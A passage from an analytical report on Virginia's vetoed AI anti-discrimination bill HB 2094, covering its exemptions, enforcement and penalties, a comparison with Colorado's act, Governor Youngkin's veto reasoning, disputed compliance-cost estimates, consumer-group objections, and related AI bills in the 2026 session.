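- The bill did not apply to insurers under the supervision of the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's insurance regulator, and subject to its rules on unfair discrimination.
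- It exempted telehealth providers, and health organisations under federal privacy law if a clinician had to act on the AI's recommendation or the AI did administrative work.
- Systems with federal approval, or that met federal standards at least as strict as the bill, were also exempt.

The bill covered consequential decisions in lending, insurance and health care, among other areas, but these exemptions would have excluded many of the companies that work in those three fields. Housing and hiring had fewer special exemptions.

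The bill's general exemptions let companies investigate fraud, conduct certain research and provide a service that a consumer specifically requested. Companies could also "take steps at the request of a consumer prior to entering into a contract". The landlord in the example could have argued that screening a rental application was such a step. That argument would probably have failed, because it would also have exempted most loans and leases, and because a landlord could give notice and still screen applicants. Under the bill, companies had to prove that an exemption applied, and courts had to read exemptions narrowly.

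### Enforcement and the cost of a violation

Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, starting on 1 July 2026. The office could have demanded documents, sought a court order to stop a violation, and asked for civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the violation was wilful. The company would also have paid the state's reasonable legal costs. Penalties would have gone to the Literary Fund, which supports public schools, so rejected tenants would have received none of the money.

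If the landlord failed to notify 200 applicants and a court counted each missing notice as a separate violation, the penalty could reach $200,000. If the failure was wilful, it would be between $200,000 and $2 million. The bill made each violation separate but did not specify how to count them, so a court might treat all the missing notices as one violation and impose far less. The developer would face its own penalties if it had not supplied the required documents.

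The landlord might also have paid nothing. Before suing, the attorney general would have had to discuss with the company whether it could fix the violation, and could then have offered it 45 days to do so, a period that Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* rightly calls discretionary. A company that discovered a violation itself would also have had a defence if it fixed the problem within 45 days, notified the attorney general, showed that it had mitigated any harm and otherwise complied with the bill.

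Applicants could not have sued under HB 2094, but the bill preserved claims under existing law. A rejected tenant who suspected racial discrimination could still have brought a fair-housing case, possibly using the landlord's notice and explanation as evidence.

### Lighter than Colorado's act

HB 2094 had the same basic structure as Colorado's act. Both distinguished developers from deployers, imposed a duty of reasonable care and gave enforcement to the attorney general alone. Most of the differences made HB 2094 more favourable to companies.

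| | Colorado's act, as passed in 2024 | HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs | Machine-learning systems only |
| Part AI plays in the decision | Assists in making it and could change the outcome | Makes it alone or without meaningful human consideration |
| People protected | Any Colorado resident | Virginia residents outside a commercial or employment context |
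| Explanation and appeal | After any adverse decision | Only if the system used data the person had not supplied |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year, and after substantial changes | Before first use and before significant updates |
| Discovery of discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No general duty to report |
| Highest ordinary penalty per violation | $20,000 | $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful |
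| Small deployers | Exempt from several duties if they have fewer than 50 employees and meet other conditions | No exemption |
| Planned start | 1 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |

The most important difference between HB 2094 and Colorado's act is how large a part AI must play in a decision for the law to apply. Both use the phrase "substantial factor", but Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law But Will the Governor Approve* (2025) notes that Virginia's bill would have applied only when AI was the principal basis for a decision. A landlord whose agent considers an AI score along with references would have duties under Colorado's act but would have had none under HB 2094. A Virginia landlord could have avoided the bill altogether by having someone properly review each application.

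Virginia's bill was stricter on small companies than Colorado's law. A landlord with ten employees who let software reject tenants would have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment in Virginia, but could have avoided both in Colorado by meeting the conditions for small deployers.

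## The veto: Youngkin's reasons, the objections and what followed

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025, hours before the midnight deadline, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Five days earlier, a spokesperson had said Youngkin was still reviewing many of the 900 bills on his desk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025).

The House of Delegates sustained the veto on 2 April. FastDemocracy lists the result but no vote count. An override was never likely because the bill had received 52 votes at its final passage in the House, 15 fewer than an override would have needed with every delegate present.

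Youngkin could instead have sent the bill back with proposed amendments. He did this with 160 bills in 2025 and vetoed 157, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). One of the bills he amended, HB 1642, would have stopped courts and prisons from basing decisions such as bail, sentencing and parole solely on an AI tool's recommendation. Youngkin clarified the wording on human decision-makers and removed a clause that left the use of such tools open to legal challenge. He vetoed another AI bill, which would have required a label on election advertising containing AI-generated or altered media, according to VPAP's *HB2479*.

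### The reasons in the veto message

Youngkin's veto message, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), is about 300 words long and cites no study, cost estimate or particular clause of the bill.

Youngkin began with his own record, writing that EO 30 and the AI Task Force had already established responsible governance of AI "across the Executive Branch". This is a weak reason to veto a bill about private employers, landlords and lenders. The National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) explains that EO 30 affected companies only if they supplied the state. Maldonado, the bill's sponsor, had answered this point before the veto. She considered the task force helpful but wanted requirements in legislation, because those "don't expire depending on who's in office", the Washington Examiner reported. She was right about the risk, since EO 30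 is no longer in force.

Youngkin argued that HB 2094 would undo Virginia's recent economic gains. He cited 10,000 new start-ups, thousands of technology jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in new economic growth. These figures describe growth before the bill, and he did not estimate how much of it the bill would undo.

Industry groups had made the same argument. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology-industry coalition Chamber of Progress, warned in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town." The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked in its *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* whether even the largest firms would invest in Virginia if other states were more welcoming.

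However, the bill's duties depended on doing business in Virginia, wherever a company had its offices. A developer that moved to North Carolina but kept selling tenant-screening software to Virginia landlords would have kept the same duties. A more plausible harm is that some developers would have stopped selling certain products in the state, which Youngkin touched on only in passing when he mentioned the "availability of innovative technology".

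His language was also close to the Trump administration's. In its letter asking for a veto, the R Street Institute (2025) quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Youngkin wrote that HB 2094 risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off". He was making a national Republican argument as well as a Virginian one, though the similar wording does not prove that he used the letter.

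His point about existing law is stronger. He wrote that many laws already protect consumers and make companies responsible for discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. The National Law Review confirms that an employer whose AI tool makes biased hiring decisions can be liable under those laws. HB 2094 itself covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the national business lobby, complained that legislators had not analysed whether Virginia law already dealt with the harms the bill addressed. It also wrote that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's general anti-discrimination law, but identified no conflict between them.

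But existing law mostly helps people after they discover that a company has wronged them. After the veto, Virginia law still did not explicitly require impact assessments, risk-management programmes or the disclosures that might have alerted a rejected tenant to a possible wrong.

Youngkin also called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry. Much of it was fairly flexible, because companies could meet many of their duties by following outside standards, which can change without a new law. The rule that deployers complete a new impact assessment for each significant update better supports his view. Some AI products change every few weeks, and Kovacevich wrote that each model update would bring additional costs. The bill's list of 19 excluded technologies would probably have become outdated too.

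Youngkin's best reason was the burden on small firms. He wrote that the bill would be especially hard on start-ups and smaller firms without large legal compliance departments, and the bill had no exemption for them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act gives small businesses explicit relief. The Chamber also cited its own finding that 98% of small businesses use a tool with some AI in it, but this was less relevant because few of those tools are used to decide who gets a job or an apartment.

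The human review needed to exempt a decision from the bill would have been little work for a small landlord with a dozen applicants. But a start-up selling software that made such decisions by itself would have had to redesign its product or comply with the bill's requirements.

Youngkin could have proposed an amendment exempting small firms, which would have addressed much of this objection. His other reasons applied to companies of any size, so he probably would have opposed the amended bill too.

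### Where the $30 million came from

Two legal articles published four days after the veto mention compliance costs of "nearly $30 million" for AI developers, a figure that does not appear in Youngkin's message. *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), by the law firm Jackson Lewis in the National Law Review, places the figure between two sentences on the message, so a reader could easily take it for Youngkin's own. The other article attributes it to unnamed "industry analysts".

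According to CIO Dive, a February 2025 analysis by the Chamber of Progress put the cost to Virginia's "AI innovators" at $290 million, about ten times the "nearly $30 million" in the two legal articles. The smaller figure may be the same estimate with a misplaced decimal point, since $29 million is nearly $30 million. Or it may cover only developers, while Kovacevich applied the larger figure to all of Virginia's AI "stakeholders". Neither legal article names its source, so it is uncertain whether the two figures are connected.

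Kovacevich did not explain how many companies the $290 million covered, what each would pay, or whether the cost was annual. He valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, so the $290 million equals about 17% of the sector's value. Some of the cost would have fallen on employers and landlords outside the sector, but the total still looks high for a bill whose requirements many companies could have avoided through human review.

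Another opponent's estimate was too wide to be of much use. In January 2025, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *VIPP Press Release HB2094 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the annual cost at between $10,000 and $500,000 for a small business and potentially more than $10 million for a large corporation. Across the small-business range, $290 million would pay for a year of compliance for anywhere from 580 to 29,000 businesses.

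The state estimated only the cost of enforcement. The attorney general's office would have needed three more staff at $425,475 a year, according to the Virginia Legislative Information System. R Street expected the number of staff to grow, and objected that no state agency had studied the bill's wider effect on Virginia businesses. This was a reasonable criticism of how the General Assembly had handled the bill, but it also means that opponents had no official analysis to support their predictions of economic damage.

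### Opposition from consumer groups

Maldonado had tried to satisfy both businesses and consumer advocates, whose views she called "often diametrically opposed", according to Pluribus News. In the end, leading groups on both sides opposed the bill.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, testified against HB 2094. In its *VA letter on HB 2094* (2025), EPIC told legislators that without substantial improvements the bill would leave Virginians without meaningful protection, and criticised its narrow coverage, broad exemptions, limits on consumers' rights and weak enforcement. Consumer Reports, a consumer-advocacy group, "wholeheartedly" supported the bill's aim but opposed the bill unless legislators fixed the definitions of high-risk AI and "substantial factor".

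EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) objects that the bill regulated only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" important decisions. This slightly exaggerates how little the bill covered, because it omits the "substantial factor" test, though that test was also narrow. EPIC also objects that the bill excluded workers, which is a fair criticism for existing employees but probably not for job applicants.

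After the veto, EPIC's Kara Williams wrote that the group was "pleased" because the bill had too many loopholes to protect people from discriminatory AI (EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025)). EPIC still considered regulation of these decisions urgent and hoped to work with Virginia legislators on a stronger bill the next year.

It is unlikely that EPIC and the industry groups were both right about the bill's effects. A cost of $290 million implies that a great many companies would have had to test their systems and notify applicants, but few would have had to comply if the bill was "almost meaningless in practice", as EPIC put it. EPIC's account is more convincing because the bill defined high-risk systems narrowly, though some companies it did not cover would still have paid lawyers to confirm that.

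Other advocates thought a limited law was better than none. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had supported the bill and hoped legislators would return to the issue. Maldonado said she was disappointed and that the bill would have ensured AI "could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care, education and other areas, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025). This overstates the bill's effect. It required reasonable care, which would not have guaranteed that AI didn't discriminate, and it exempted many health-care organisations.

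### HB 2124, signed on the same day

Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's AI bills, HB 2124, on the day of the veto. The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia House Bill HB2124* (2025) would have extended the laws on insulting words, slander and libel to "synthetic digital content", meaning realistic but false AI-generated audio, images, text or video of a person. It would also have made using this content to commit fraud a separate misdemeanour and allowed the person depicted to sue.

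Youngkin cited existing libel law as a reason to veto HB 2094, but he approved HB 2124, which updated libel law for AI. The two decisions can be reconciled because HB 2124 punished particular misuses after they happened and put no continuing duties on companies, while HB 2094 required companies to act before anyone was harmed.

Youngkin's signature on HB 2124 had little immediate effect. The Transparency Coalition wrote that the bill would "become the law of the land", but its last clause kept the main provisions from taking effect unless the General Assembly passed them again in 2026. Only a study by a work group under the attorney general could go ahead.

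The work group, which included Maldonado, police, prosecutors and technology experts, doubted that the new fraud offence would be useful. Prosecutors would have had to prove the fraud and also prove, almost certainly with expert testimony, that the content was synthetic. This would have added only a misdemeanour to what was often already a felony. Existing law could punish the fraud without proof that AI was involved, according to the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Synthetic Digital Content Workgroup Report per Chapter 407 Enactment Clause 2* (2026). The group suggested a more serious offence or longer sentences for fraud committed with synthetic content.

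These findings support Youngkin's view of existing law in the case of fraud. They are less relevant to hiring or housing, because fraud victims, unlike many rejected applicants, usually find out they were harmed.

The General Assembly probably did not pass the provisions again. On 19 August 2026, the Code of Virginia's *§ 8.01-45. Action for insulting words* still had its old wording and did not mention synthetic content.

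### Colorado's delay and Virginia's 2026 session

Colorado officials also had doubts about their state's act, the model for HB 2094. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 while expressing concern about its effect on the technology industry, and by March 2025 legislators were considering whether to weaken it, according to Kovacevich's article in Cardinal News. In August 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. When Virginia's legislators met in January 2026, they still had no evidence from Colorado of what such a law would cost or whether it would reduce discrimination.

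Democrats now held the governor's office and a larger majority in the House, so a Republican veto was no longer an obstacle. Most AI bills still failed or were held over until 2027.

Many of them stopped in the House technology committee, chaired by Democrat Cliff Hayes, who had voted for HB 2094. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reports three conditions that Hayes set for AI bills. A bill could not conflict with the Consumer Data Protection Act, cost the state much money, or clash with an executive order President Trump issued in late 2025. In that order, Trump threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia's allocation was close to $1.5 billion, about five times the Chamber of Progress's estimate of what HB 2094 would have cost.

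Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and told VPM News that "it's not always the greatest thing to be first". Maldonado questioned whether Trump's order was constitutional, but acknowledged that the House was weighing the risk that the federal government would target Virginia. Spanberger's office said it was working with sponsors so that AI bills would meet workers' needs, protect the broadband money and fit her goal of making Virginia "the top state in the nation for business".

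The closest successors to HB 2094 each took up only part of its subject:

- HB 999 would have made it unlawful to rely on an automated system that caused discrimination in areas such as housing and credit. According to VPAP's *HB999* (2026), it worked through existing civil-rights laws, and a subcommittee voted 5–0 to set it aside. It failed on 18 February, as LegiList's *HB 999* (2026) shows.
- HB 1514 would have required state agencies that used automated systems in employment decisions to disclose this, test the systems every year and let people opt out (VPAP's *HB1514* (2026)). It also failed on 18 February, in the Appropriations Committee, according to LegiList's *HB 1514* (2026).
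- The FAIR AI Act would have required developers of large AI models to disclose basic facts, such as a model's name and release date. It would also have stopped companies from defending themselves in court by blaming the AI, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 713* (2026). It did not require impact assessments or explanations for rejected applicants. The Senate version failed.

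Kovacevich had urged Virginia to strengthen its civil-rights laws instead of passing HB 2094. HB 999 would have done this without requiring a risk-management programme, but it still did not pass the House.

A new Senate bill would have regulated health insurers more strictly than HB 2094, which exempted insurers under state supervision. The Senate bill would have banned insurers from denying claims on the basis of AI alone and given patients a fast external appeal. It passed the Senate 23–16, but the House held it over until 2027, according to Cardinal News' *From artificial intelligence to zoos* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Saddam Salim, blamed the delay on the broadband threat. The House also held over a bill on chatbots and minors that had passed the Senate 39–1.

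Spanberger did sign some AI legislation, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026). One law requires guidance on the safe use of AI in schools and creates a pilot programme to help school divisions adopt it, which gives the state's work with schools a statutory basis that EO 30 lacked. Another concerns independent organisations that check whether AI models could cause injury or property damage. An earlier version would have had VITA license these organisations, but the final law only requires the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which studied HB 2094's predecessor in 2024, to evaluate the idea and report by 1 November 2026.
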